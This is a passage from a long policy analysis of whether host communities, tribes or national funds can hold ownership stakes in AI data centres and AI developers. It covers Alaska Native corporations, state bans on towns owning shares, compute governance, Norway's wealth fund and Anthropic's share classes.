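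Sweden had a similar argument. In the 1970s the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to union-run funds. Business owners fought the plan, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that year, in which the funds bought shares with tax revenue. A new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election. Meidner's funds would have needed decades to reach half ownership, while Sanders's would reach it within months.

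### Local shares or national ones?

A national stake in AI developers would give the public a share of any jump in their profits, which a share of a campus with a fixed rent would miss. It could also benefit people who lose work to AI, such as illustrators and call-centre workers, who may live hundreds of miles from the nearest data centre and have no claim on any host community's money. A national fund would spread its risk across many companies, unlike a town with shares in one campus.

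But split among all Americans, the money would come to little per person. A free 5% share of the campus would pay each of the host town's 10,000 residents $480 a year. Paying every American that much would take $164 billion a year. At a 4% payout, a national fund would need $4.1 trillion of shares, or 29% of the combined value of all the companies in Sanders's bill. Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, 5% of it would pay each American only $50 a year.

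A national payment also would not reflect local harm. Somebody living 500 feet from a row of diesel generators would receive the same $5 as somebody who has never seen a data centre. The fund's vote at an AI developer's annual meeting would not help neighbours who want a lower noise limit either. A host town can bargain for both a lower limit and money because it controls a site and a permit. If developers came to see a national fund as their contribution to the public, they might offer host towns less.

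The federal government, unlike a town, may not need to own shares to receive part of the profits. It already collects 21% of companies' taxable profit, and taking 5% of what remains would be equivalent to raising the tax rate to about 25%. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing AI to help people it displaces, and Euronews reports that Anthropic has floated a "digital dividend" paid for by a tax on the AI sector.

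Shares have a clear advantage over a profits tax because they have value before a company makes any profit. A fund that received 5% of OpenAI today could sell it for billions of dollars, while a tax on the company's profits might raise nothing for years.

A country could have local and national stakes at once, but under Sanders's bill the national stake would reduce the local one. The company that owns the 300-megawatt campus collects $500 million a year in rent, so it would have to give half its shares to the federal fund. The town's 5% would shrink to 2.5%, and its residents would get $240 a year instead of $480. The fund's half of the cash would come to 14 cents for each American. The bill also forbids any entity in another line of business from holding shares in a qualifying AI company, which might bar a tribal company that runs a casino from owning part of a data centre. Congress could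 fix both problems by exempting shares that host communities own.

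## Who counts as the affected community, and who would hold its shares?

One AI campus can affect a few hundred neighbours who hear it, millions of people on the same power grid, and workers on other continents. A 5% stake would pay each person a useful sum only if a fairly small group shared it, and that group is hard to choose. In 1971 Congress gave Alaska Natives shares in new companies based on their ancestry and date of birth, and those companies have spent decades debating whether to admit people born too late to qualify. Many American towns could not hold a stake themselves, because their state constitutions forbid them to own shares in companies.

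### How far the harm spreads

The table divides the $4.8 million a year from a free 5% share of the 300-megawatt campus among different groups:

| Group | People | Each person's yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours close enough to hear the campus | 500 | $9,600 |
| The town | 10,000 | $480 |
| Customer service workers in the United States | 2.8 million | $1.70 |
| Everyone served by the PJM grid | 67 million | 7 cents |
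| People in countries without an AI data centre | Billions | Less than a cent |

The first two population figures are illustrative. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, mostly in the East, and Washington, D.C.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (2026), which draws on private discussions with developers, officials, utilities and residents, describes the direct effects of data centers as concentrated. Noise mainly affects the nearest homes, because in open air, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A stake could pay those households well, but it wouldn't make the campus quieter. The AI Now Institute recommends strict local noise rules instead.

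Water use affects a different area, because a campus that pumps groundwater can affect everyone with a well in the same aquifer, including people in the next county. They could share in a stake only if its holder served the whole aquifer. Using town limits can also leave out the people most affected, as when the city of Saline got a recreation centre for a data centre in the township next door.

Higher electricity bills affect people over a much wider area. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power plants for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each person on the grid, and repaying it would take more than 1,900 stakes like the town's. Regulators can help these customers more directly by charging data centres more.

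People along a new power line may live far from the data centres that need it. One proposed line would run 67 miles through three Maryland counties, partly because demand from data centres in the region is growing. People along the line would gain nothing from shares offered to residents near a campus in Virginia, but they could own part of the line itself. A 5% stake in the $200 million line described earlier would pay 500 households about $1,000 each in the first year. Each household would have to pay $10,000 for its share unless it received the share free.

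Workers who lose jobs to AI are harder to reach through any one site. A model trained in Texas can replace call-centre staff in Ohio or Manila, and nobody can trace a lost job to a particular building. An American national fund could include the staff in Ohio but not those in Manila. In 2025 Zoe Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. People in other countries may still lose work to AI or suffer from the emissions of its power plants, but no local or American scheme would give them shares.

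A scheme can pay some groups more than others. If half of the $4.8 million went to the nearest 500 people and half to the whole town, each of those 500 would get $5,040 a year and everyone else in town would get $240. People living just outside the boundary would still get much less than those just inside it.

### How Alaska drew the line

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of December 1971 ended Indigenous claims to most of Alaska in return for 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. Congress gave the land to 12 new regional corporations and about 200 new village corporations instead of tribal governments. The U.S. Code's *Regional Corporations* required each region to bring together people with a common heritage as far as practicable.

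Anyone who was at least one-quarter Alaska Native and born by 18 December 1971 could claim 100 shares. About 74,000 people had enrolled by 1973, according to White's *A Tradition of Belonging*. Under the law, children born later could only inherit shares or receive them as gifts.

Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes how this rule affected Justin Mitchak Gatten, an Iñupiat man, then 37, who had inherited 10 shares in the village corporation at Utqiagvik, on Alaska's northern coast. Original shareholders could apply for a plot to build on, but he could not. He rented an old hut with his wife and four children, although the corporation owned 340 square miles nearby, most of it unoccupied.

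Congress later changed the law to let corporations issue new shares to descendants, but only if existing shareholders agree. New shares usually reduce existing shareholders' dividends. Gerad Godfrey, a shareholder in Afognak Native Corporation who was born too late for original shares, opposes issuing more. He argues that the older generation gave up its early timber income to build the business. Gatten told Alaska Public Media that he was grateful to the original shareholders but thought everyone should get "a piece of the pie".

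At Bristol Bay, in south-western Alaska, support for admitting descendants as shareholders rose from 27% in 1984 to 47% in 1994 and 72% in 2024, according to Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024). In a 2014 survey, 50% made their support conditional on keeping their dividends. Shareholders approved the change in October 2025 with about 86% in favour, as KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025) reports.

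Each descendant will get 20 shares. The corporation started with about 5,500 shareholders, who held 550,000 shares. If all 12,000 eligible descendants enrol, they will add 240,000 shares. With the same total payout, the dividend per share would then be 30% lower, compared with 69% lower if each descendant had been given 100 shares. The corporation hopes to earn enough for existing shareholders' dividends to keep rising anyway.

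Other corporations have softened the effect in different ways:

| Corporation | What descendants get | What limits the dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol Bay | 20 shares | The shares return to the corporation when the holder dies |
| Bering Straits | 50 shares | Descendants get half the original allotment |
| Doyon | 30 shares at birth and 70 at age 18 | Most of the shares come later |
| Kuukpik | 50 shares, then 5 a year for ten years | The increase is gradual |
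| Sealaska | Shares from age 18 | Elders got 100 extra non-voting shares |

Bering Straits Native Corporation announced its vote the same week as Bristol Bay's (*2025 Annual Meeting Election Results*, 2025). By White's count, nine of the 12 regional corporations now offer shares to descendants, up from six in 2021. Very few village corporations had done so by 2021, partly because they would have to pay for surveys, lawyers and actuaries.

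A rule that admits more people can still include some siblings and exclude others. In 2022, Sealaska, in south-eastern Alaska, dropped its one-quarter ancestry requirement for descendants. This allowed Tracy and Penny Allen to enrol, but not their older siblings Gary and Lynn, who were born before the 1971 cutoff, according to Sealaska's *Allen Sisters Celebrate Increased Voting Rights with Class D Shares* (2022). The original ancestry rule still applies to people of that age, and only Congress can change it.

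Dividends vary widely. In 2021 Afognak, by then a large government contractor, paid about $20,000 on 100 shares. Utqiagvik's corporation paid about $2,000 that year and had paid over $1,000 only twice in six years. Koniag (2025), the regional corporation for the Kodiak area, where Afognak is also based, raised its dividend to $33 a share, or $3,300 on 100 shares. The gaps would probably be wider if the 1971 law did not require the regional corporations to share 70% of their timber and mineral income with one another.

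A small shareholder can still gain influence. Hallie Bissett inherited three shares in Cook Inlet Region Inc., which sometimes paid her $20 a quarter, and she won a seat on its board.

Where ownership follows ancestry, shareholders have also moved away from the land. When Bristol Bay's chief executive, Jason Metrokin, joined the corporation 20 years ago, more than half of its shareholders lived in the region. About a third do now, and about a fifth live outside Alaska. That may suit a settlement for lost land. But if a data centre's shares passed from parent to child, people who had never lived with its noise could own most of them within two generations, while the families next door owned none.

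### Six possible holders

| Holder | Who votes | Who is paid | Who can sell | How insiders could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Registered voters, through the council | The town's budget | The council | Officials sell the shares cheaply or spend the income on supporters |
| Tribal government or its company | Enrolled members, through the tribal council | The tribal budget, or members directly | The council or the company's directors | Directors make large decisions without consulting members |
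| Charitable trust | Trustees | Projects that fit the trust's purpose | Trustees | Trustees choose their own successors and fund their friends |
| Cooperative | Members, usually one vote each | Members | Members, often only back to the cooperative | A small group wins elections that few people attend |
| Individual residents | Shareholders, usually one vote per share | Shareholders | Each resident | Outsiders buy out residents who need cash |
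| Community Equity Endowment | Residents vote on spending, while votes in the project depend on the deal | Grants or payments that residents choose | The fund, within the limits of the deal | The developer picks the board or defines success narrowly |

A town is the simplest holder because it already has elections, auditors and a way to spend money. Its council also approves the developer's permits, so a stake would give it a financial reason to overlook complaints about noise.

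A tribe can avoid that conflict by keeping its company separate from its regulators. The tribe decides who its members are, and they may include people who live elsewhere and exclude some who live on the reservation. Members may struggle to sue, because American tribes are generally immune from lawsuits unless the tribe or Congress allows them.

A trust can protect money from politicians, but its independence can leave residents without control, as happened with the Ok Tedi trust and some South African community trusts. Published accounts help, but owners may not get them. According to Dorsey & Whitney, a law firm, many smaller village corporations will disclose less to the public under a 2026 Alaska law.

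Cooperatives and resident investors have mostly bought ordinary property. Shelterforce, a magazine about community development, describes a shopping plaza in Portland, Oregon, where residents of four postal districts can buy shares for $10 to $100 a month. Renters, who make up two-thirds of the area's residents, can invest on the same terms as homeowners. More than 160 families received dividends averaging 9.3% in 2019. A similar scheme in San Diego, launched in 2007, never became profitable.

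A data centre costs far more than a plaza, so the same investment buys a much smaller share. The Aspen Institute (2025) describes a Chicago property fund in which 380 local people invested an average of $2,270 and earned about 5% a year, or roughly $114. At that average, the town would need more than 9,000 investors to buy 5% of the campus at cost, and it has 10,000 residents, including children.

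The *Community Equity Endowment* would spare residents the cost. Theodos, Edmonds and Tangherlini (2021), in *Community Equity Endowments*, proposed it for neighbourhoods where developers are building. They wrote for the Urban Institute, a research organisation, and Emerson Collective, the investment and philanthropic company founded by Laurene Powell Jobs, has since developed the idea. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, apply it to data centres. It would work in three steps:

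1. The developer and socially minded investors each put part of their shares into a fund.
2. If the project succeeds, the fund receives part of any windfall.
3. Residents decide how to use the money, for example on cash payments, emergency grants or savings accounts for children. They could also take their share as computing time.

How much residents receive depends heavily on how the contract defines a windfall. The campus makes $96 million a year. If the contract counts only cash above a 12% yearly return on the owners' $420 million, the windfall would be about $46 million. A 5% share of that would pay $230 per resident, less than half of what an ordinary free share would pay.

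The model has barely begun. According to Connect Money's *Dana Hall* (2026), Emerson Collective is trying it in Congress Heights, a neighbourhood of Washington, D.C., where a community board has a written governance charter. The model's promoters have interests in AI. Goetzel and colleagues note that Emerson has invested in OpenAI, and Goetzel has advised a company that is becoming a hyperscaler.

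In a separate post, Goetzel compares the endowment to OpenAI's old rule that capped investors' profits and sent any excess to its non-profit parent. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025, so a host community would want a contract that the developer could not change alone.

### Why many towns cannot own shares

In the nineteenth century, American towns borrowed heavily to buy shares in railways, and many were left with debts when the companies failed or never built the line. Voters in many states responded by writing bans into their constitutions. The Ohio Constitution's *Article VIII, Section 6*, forbids any law that would allow a town, "by vote of its citizens, or otherwise, to become a stockholder" in a company. It also stops towns from lending their credit to companies, for example by guaranteeing a loan.

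Arizona's version is broader. According to Justia's *Article 9 Section 7*, a town may not "become a subscriber to, or a shareholder in, any company or corporation", or own anything jointly with one. Neither text makes an exception for free shares, so donating the shares would not solve the problem.

Courts have read such bans broadly. In *State v. City of Key West*, a Florida court cited an Ohio ruling that a city may not co-own property. That would seem to bar a city from owning a share of a building directly, without a company.

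Some state constitutions allow local governments to own certain assets jointly with private companies. Florida's now allows this for power plants and transmission lines, according to 50 Constitutions, an online collection of state constitutions. A Florida town might therefore be able to own part of the power plant beside a data centre, even if it could not own part of the data centre.

North Dakota lets cities run almost any business but not own shares in one, according to 50 Constitutions' *Article X Section 18*. A city there might build and own a small data centre outright, though it would bear all the risk. Arizona makes an exception for shares that state funds hold as investments, so the state could own a stake and pass on the income.

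Towns can also contract for a royalty or part of the profits without owning shares, or the developer can give the shares to an independent charity. A court might still object if the council controlled the charity or put public money into it. State bans on towns owning shares do not bind tribal governments, which is one reason so many American examples of ownership are tribal.

Giving shares to residents individually raises a separate problem, because federal law requires anyone who offers shares to register the offer, which is expensive, or qualify for an exemption. Many private offerings are in practice open only to *accredited investors*, who mostly qualify by having more than $1 million besides their home or an income above $200,000. Crowdfunding rules let ordinary people invest limited sums, and since 2021 a company has been able to raise up to $5 million a year this way, enough to buy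 about 1.2% of the campus. Another exemption, Regulation A, allows up to $75 million but requires more paperwork.

Free shares may need an exemption too. In 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission brought cases against companies that gave free shares to people who signed up online, because the companies got something of value in return. A developer that gave shares to residents who promised not to oppose its permit could face the same argument. Congress avoided these problems in Alaska by exempting Native corporations from federal securities laws.

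Germany does not have this obstacle. Hundreds of its towns own companies, known as *Stadtwerke*, that supply electricity, gas, water and heat, and many towns use the profits to cover losses on buses and swimming pools. State laws generally allow a town to hold shares in a company if the company serves a public purpose and the town has limited liability and adequate influence over the company. A 5% stake with no seat on the board might not give the town enough influence.

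German towns have also suffered the kind of losses that worried nineteenth-century Americans. Cities in the Ruhr, including Essen and Dortmund, held large stakes in the power company RWE and had to cover budget shortfalls when it suspended the dividend on its ordinary shares in 2016.

### Newcomers, tenants and people not yet born

If a developer gave shares to everyone living in the town on the day it signed the agreement, a family that left the next week would be paid for decades, while one that arrived a year later would live with the noise and receive nothing. Paying only current residents solves this, but each new arrival then reduces everyone else's payment. If the town grew from 10,000 to 12,000 people, each resident's payment would fall from $480 to $400, which would give voters another reason to oppose new housing.

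The town could ask newcomers to wait a year, as Alaska does with its dividend. A private trust probably has more freedom than a government to favour long-standing residents.

Tenants who qualify for payments can still lose the benefit to higher rents. A payment of $480 per person a year is worth about $100 a month to a household of two or three. If homes are scarce and only residents qualify, more people will want to live there, and landlords can raise rents. If the money comes as a property tax credit, tenants may not receive any of it. Fixed sums for people who already live in the town would be harder for landlords to capture, but they would leave out newcomers.

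People not yet born cannot vote on the deal, and current residents have little reason to save for them. Under Bristol Bay's approach, a descendant's shares return to the corporation at death, which keeps some available for later generations. A trust could do the same for a town by holding all the shares permanently and paying whoever lives there.

### What a ban on resale costs

Alaska Native shares cannot be sold, used as security for a loan or seized by creditors. The 1971 law would have lifted these restrictions after 20 years, but Native leaders persuaded Congress to keep them. Shareholders can still vote to make their corporation's stock saleable, but none had done so when *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* was written. Native leaders may have feared an outcome like the one in Russia in the early 1990s, when the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares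 in state companies and many people sold theirs cheaply to managers and speculators.

The ban has a price for each owner, especially if moving away means losing the share. The value of such a share today is

*V* = *d* × (*x* + *x*² + … + *x*¹⁵), where *x* = *q* ÷ (1 + *i*)

Here *d* is the yearly dividend, *i* the interest rate and *q* the chance that the holder is still a resident a year later. At 5% interest, the town's $480 a year for 15 years is worth the $5,000 or so calculated earlier if the holder can keep or sell the share on leaving. If the holder loses the share on leaving or dying, it is worth about $3,500 when the chance of that is 5% a year, and about $2,600 when it is 10%. The project still pays out the same total, so the money that leavers lose goes to remaining and new residents.

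A resident also couldn't sell shares to spread the risk, and would lose any claim on the much larger income the campus might earn if its tenant renewed the lease. Without a market price, owners would find it harder to notice bad management.

Some schemes allow limited sales. The Portland plaza's investors can cash out, and some housing cooperatives let members sell at a capped price. A town's trust could buy back the shares of residents who move away, but it would need cash when people were most anxious to sell. If 1,000 residents left in one year, perhaps after hearing that the tenant might go, paying them $5,000 each would cost more than that year's dividend. The trust would have to keep a reserve, which would reduce payments in ordinary years, or buy shares back for less than they are worth.

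## Would owners have a say in how AI is built and used?

A community that owned 5% of a data centre building would have no say over the AI inside it and little say over the company that owns it. Its influence over noise, water and expansion would come mostly from permits and contracts. The companies that run the chips, the developers that rent them and the governments that regulate both have power over the AI. Buying shares in an AI developer would add little influence. At Anthropic, a single share held by the founders outvotes all the public shareholders together. Publicly owned computers give public bodies control over what runs on them, but the largest machine described below has less than a tenth as many chips as one mid-sized commercial campus.

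### Three kinds of say

Residents who want a say in a data centre can mean very different things by it:

| Say over | Typical decisions | Who usually decides | What a 5% owner can do with its votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site | Noise, water, generators, expansion | Local and state officials through permits, and the tenant day to day | Almost nothing |
| The project company | Borrowing, selling the campus, choosing a new tenant | The majority owner | Object and be outvoted |
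| The AI | Which models to train or run, and for whom | The tenant, its customers and national governments | Nothing |

Most complaints people make to their councils are about the site. Some supporters hope ownership would give the public a voice on safety or on military uses of AI, which belong in the last row.

### From a town's vote to a model

The town's influence over the 300-megawatt campus starts with its 5% of the votes at the project company's shareholder meeting. Under ordinary voting rules, the majority owner picks every director, and the directors pick the manager.

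The project company's most important contract is its lease, which gives the tenant exclusive use of the building in return for 15 years of rent. As long as the tenant pays and obeys the law, the project company ordinarily cannot tell it what to do with its computers, even if the community owns the whole company. The owners could try to add conditions when the lease comes up for renewal, but by then the tenant will have more bargaining power than they do.

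The tenant chooses the chips and the customers. It may run its own models there or rent the capacity to an AI developer, which probably uses many other sites. Anthropic has $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). If Anthropic were the tenant, the campus's entire $7.5 billion rent would be less than 2% of that total.

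A trained AI model is also easy to move, because it is a set of files that the developer can copy to another building. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) ranks AI work by how portable it is. Training is the hardest to move, because thousands of chips must work in step in one place. Running a finished model for users is easier to move, though it should stay fairly close to them. An owner who managed to stop work at one campus might delay a training run, but would barely affect a model that people already use.

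Cruzes, an engineer at the network equipment maker Ciena, distinguishes formal ownership from the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. Shares in a building give the town a small amount of formal ownership but none of that ability.

Owners can have more influence over how AI is used if their company owns the chips and rents them out, because it can refuse a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence had used its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's managers made that decision under pressure from journalists and staff. Even with lenders covering most of the chips' cost, a community would pay nearly $200 million for 5% of a company that owned all the campus's chips. It would then have only 5% of the votes on such a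 decision, if the managers put it to a vote at all.

### Rights that reach further than a vote

A small owner can sometimes win a board seat through *cumulative voting*, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. To be certain of electing one of *D* directors, an owner needs more than 1 ÷ (*D* + 1) of the shares, which is more than 12.5% for a seven-member board. A town with 5% could be certain of electing a director only if the board had at least 20 members, so in practice it would have to negotiate for a seat.

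A board seat would let the town question contracts early. But directors generally owe their loyalty to the company, so the town's director could not vote for a quieter, less profitable campus just because the neighbours wanted it. The director would probably also have to keep the lease secret from residents. Some kinds of company can relax these duties by contract, and a town would need to ask for that before signing.

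A single special share can carry the right to veto a list of decisions, as the US government's golden share in US Steel does. The most useful list for a town would cover expansion beyond an agreed number of megawatts, extra generators, a sale of the campus, slower repayment of the debt, and contracts with the majority owner's other companies.

Lenders would probably require the town's veto to end if they took over the company, which is when the town might need it most. A limit on size or noise that the parties record against the land can bind later owners too, and it does not require the town to own anything.

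The Morongo Band's land gave it the right to refuse the power line, and it used that right to get both a better route and a stake. A town's nearest equivalent is its control over zoning and permits. That control is strongest before construction, and Frederick County bargained part of it away by freezing its rules.

A lease could in principle forbid some uses of the building or require the tenant to report on them. Of the owners' possible rights, only this one could extend to the AI itself, and the town's co-owners would have good reason to reject it. If the tenant accepted such a clause in exchange for 2% less rent, the owners would lose $10 million of their $96 million a year, with the town losing $0.5 million and its co-owners $9.5 million. The lenders would also object, because the bonds depend on a lease that neither the tenant nor the landlord can easily end.

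The landlord would also struggle to check compliance. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a *compute provider*, a company that supplies computing to others, can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing it uses. To find out what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data. A landlord that only owns the building knows less than the provider, though its electricity meters may give some clues, since training draws power in sharper bursts than running a model does.

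A modest reporting clause is more realistic. It could require the tenant to publish its yearly water and electricity use, its generator hours, the names of the companies using the building, and the share of computing that goes to training. Residents often lack even the water and electricity figures now. A city can ask for the same information in a development agreement, without a community ownership stake.

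### Compute as a point of control over AI

Many researchers think that whoever controls computing can influence AI, and supporters of community ownership could reasonably use the same argument. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave an early full statement of it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They point out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. Governments can detect large collections of chips, deny people access to them and measure how much computing they do. Only a few companies can make the best ones. A government could therefore use its control of computing to learn who is building powerful AI, steer resources towards beneficial projects and enforce rules.

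Heim and colleagues describe how compute providers could protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, check that customers meet legal requirements, and cut off those who do not. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments when they check customers' identities.

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took a step in this direction by requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 300-megawatt campus would hold roughly 150,000 current chips, at about 2 kilowatts each including the equipment around them. If each chip can do 2.5 quadrillion operations a second and runs at 30% of that speed, the campus could reach the order's threshold in about ten days.

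The proposal closest to shared ownership is a speculative one that Sastry and colleagues call multiparty control. Engineers would modify the chips so that a very large training run could start only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures. Nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard, which requires more than one authorised person to unlock them. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, but the proposal does not include host communities or shareholders.

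Nothing technical would stop a government from giving one of these keys to a body that represents affected communities. But Sastry and colleagues warn that every holder of a veto can block useful work. Each holder would also need sensitive details of the training run to make a sensible decision, and a town council could hardly judge whether a model is dangerous. Unless the rule applied at every large data centre, the developer would move the run to a data centre without it.

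Controlling compute is also becoming a less complete way to control AI. Developers need less compute each year to build a model of a given ability, and small specialised models may be dangerous without needing a large data centre campus. Sastry and colleagues expected both problems in 2024, but argued that the most capable models would still need the most compute.

Controls built into chips would probably move power away from communities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that technology for switching chips off remotely would concentrate control in the few countries that produce chips, above all the United States. Countries that import chips would have good reason to resist such controls, no matter how many data centers they own.

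### Whose law binds a data centre's operator?

Owning a data centre does not determine which government can give orders to the company running it, because a government can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over what happens on its territory. Under a 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, US authorities can demand data that an American company stores in another country. For this reason, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used public information to record the nationality of each operator across 775 existing or planned data centre projects, together worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States.

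| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | Less than 1% |
| Companies from the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | Less than 1% | Less than 1% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

About 54% of the world's large-scale computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the capacity elsewhere, the US government may have some legal claim over about 76% of the total. Richardson and colleagues call this a rough estimate. They used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, finished collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and found little public information on Chinese projects. A legal claim also does not guarantee control, because a host government may resist it or a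 company may not cooperate.

Public, private and mixed ownership were about equally common among the projects, so many governments already own all or part of a data centre on their territory. Those that hired an American operator may have much less control than they expected. Even a sole owner chooses who runs the building only once, when it signs the operating contract. The duties that Heim and colleagues propose would also fall on operators, who have the records and can cut off a customer. A part owner usually has neither the records nor that power. The Woodland Cree may find themselves in this position with their 51% share in a partnership that the developer manages.

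Governments can regulate operators without owning shares, and most of the power over compute comes from regulation. A host community might gain more influence over AI by lobbying its national government for rules than by buying a stake in a data center.

Companies have noticed how much governments want control. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) describe technology firms selling "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to states and communities. They compare these deals with the twentieth-century concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East while the host states kept formal sovereignty. The comparison is imperfect because the oil companies were buying a resource and AI companies are selling one, but in both cases the outside company may keep control of the technology.

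Yew and colleagues also cite data principles that First Nations in Canada have developed since 1998, which list ownership, control, access and possession as separate rights. The Wiikwemkoong data centre comes close to providing all four, because the community owns the machines, runs them and keeps its own records on them. This is possible because the project is small and serves only the community.

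### What Norway's votes have changed

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is probably the best test of whether a long-term public shareholder can influence large companies. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including more than 1% of most big technology companies. It publishes its voting intentions five days before each shareholder meeting, as Norges Bank Investment Management explains in *Vår stemmegivning*. Under its rules, it generally cannot hold more than 10% of a company's votes.

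Norway's wealth fund has often voted against Tesla's pay plans for Elon Musk. In November 2025 it opposed a package worth up to $1 trillion, which passed with more than 75% of the votes cast. The fund planned to oppose the same package again in a mainly advisory vote on 3 December 2026, according to The News International's *Norway's wealth fund set to vote against Musk's Tesla pay package again* (2026).

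Norway's sovereign wealth fund has also tried to influence how companies let customers use AI. In 2026 it supported investors who wanted Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of the votes, so no shareholder proposal can pass if they oppose it. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2025, the fund supported a proposal for a report on human rights risks, but shareholders rejected it.

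Norway's sovereign wealth fund can also sell its shares in a company. The country's Council on Ethics recommends companies to exclude, and the central bank decides. In 2008, Roland Beck and Michael Fidora, economists at the European Central Bank, studied the first few years of exclusions and found no evidence that they had lowered the companies' share prices, since other investors bought the shares.

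The fund has readmitted some companies it had excluded, but the exclusion was not necessarily why they changed. It sold its shares in Rio Tinto in 2008 because of pollution from the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, and readmitted the company in 2019, after Rio Tinto had sold its interest in the mine. Indonesia's government had been pressing for majority ownership of Grasberg for years, which probably influenced that sale far more than the exclusion did.

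Asking companies to change may work better. In 2012 the fund unexpectedly published a note on how it wanted boards to behave. Ruth Aguilera and colleagues found that companies in its portfolio then moved their governance towards what the fund wanted, even though its stakes were small. But the note concerned matters such as independent directors and equal voting rights, which most investors want anyway. Far fewer investors would support a request to turn away profitable customers.

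The fund's aims limit it too. Its purpose, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* (2017), is to safeguard and build financial wealth for current and future generations. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical exclusions while experts reviewed the rules. The government feared that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which had become a large part of its value. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, an opinion article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, argues that the largest technology companies may now be shielded in practice from being sold. The fund has the best record of any shareholder of using its votes, but it had grown too dependent on AI companies to threaten to sell its shares in them.

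### Anthropic's one-share majority

Anthropic's stock market listing shows how completely a company can separate money from control. It raised $81.3 billion, a record, when it began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company has five classes of share, set out in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

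| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, at most 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | One share with 50.1% of the total |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | One share that elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
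| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on limited matters |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company as saying that holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". There are two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among the public shares. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days.

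Anthropic pledged 5% of its stock for the "public good" and put it into its Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares, which carry no votes. The fund's 846.8 million shares are worth about $63 billion at $74 each, the middle of the price range in the November filing. If the fund sold them to an outside buyer, they would convert into Class A shares, and the buyer would get votes.

The trust, by contrast, has a lot of power but no money. Its trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company, choose most of the directors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Nobody elects them on behalf of the public. Before the company settled its final structure, Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, so such a safeguard may last only as long as investors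 with enough votes support it.

Small shareholders have one unusual right in a *public benefit corporation* such as Anthropic, which must balance its owners' profits against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed company of this type can sue to enforce that balance. A town could buy that much stock. But judges normally accept a decision if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest, so the right is better suited to exposing flagrant abuse than shaping ordinary decisions.

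Anthropic's structure is extreme, but 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. Under such arrangements, a public fund could buy a great deal of AI stock and get almost no say. Some people would defend this on safety grounds, and it may be true that ordinary shareholders would press a company to release products sooner.

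### Would public shares make governments favour AI companies?

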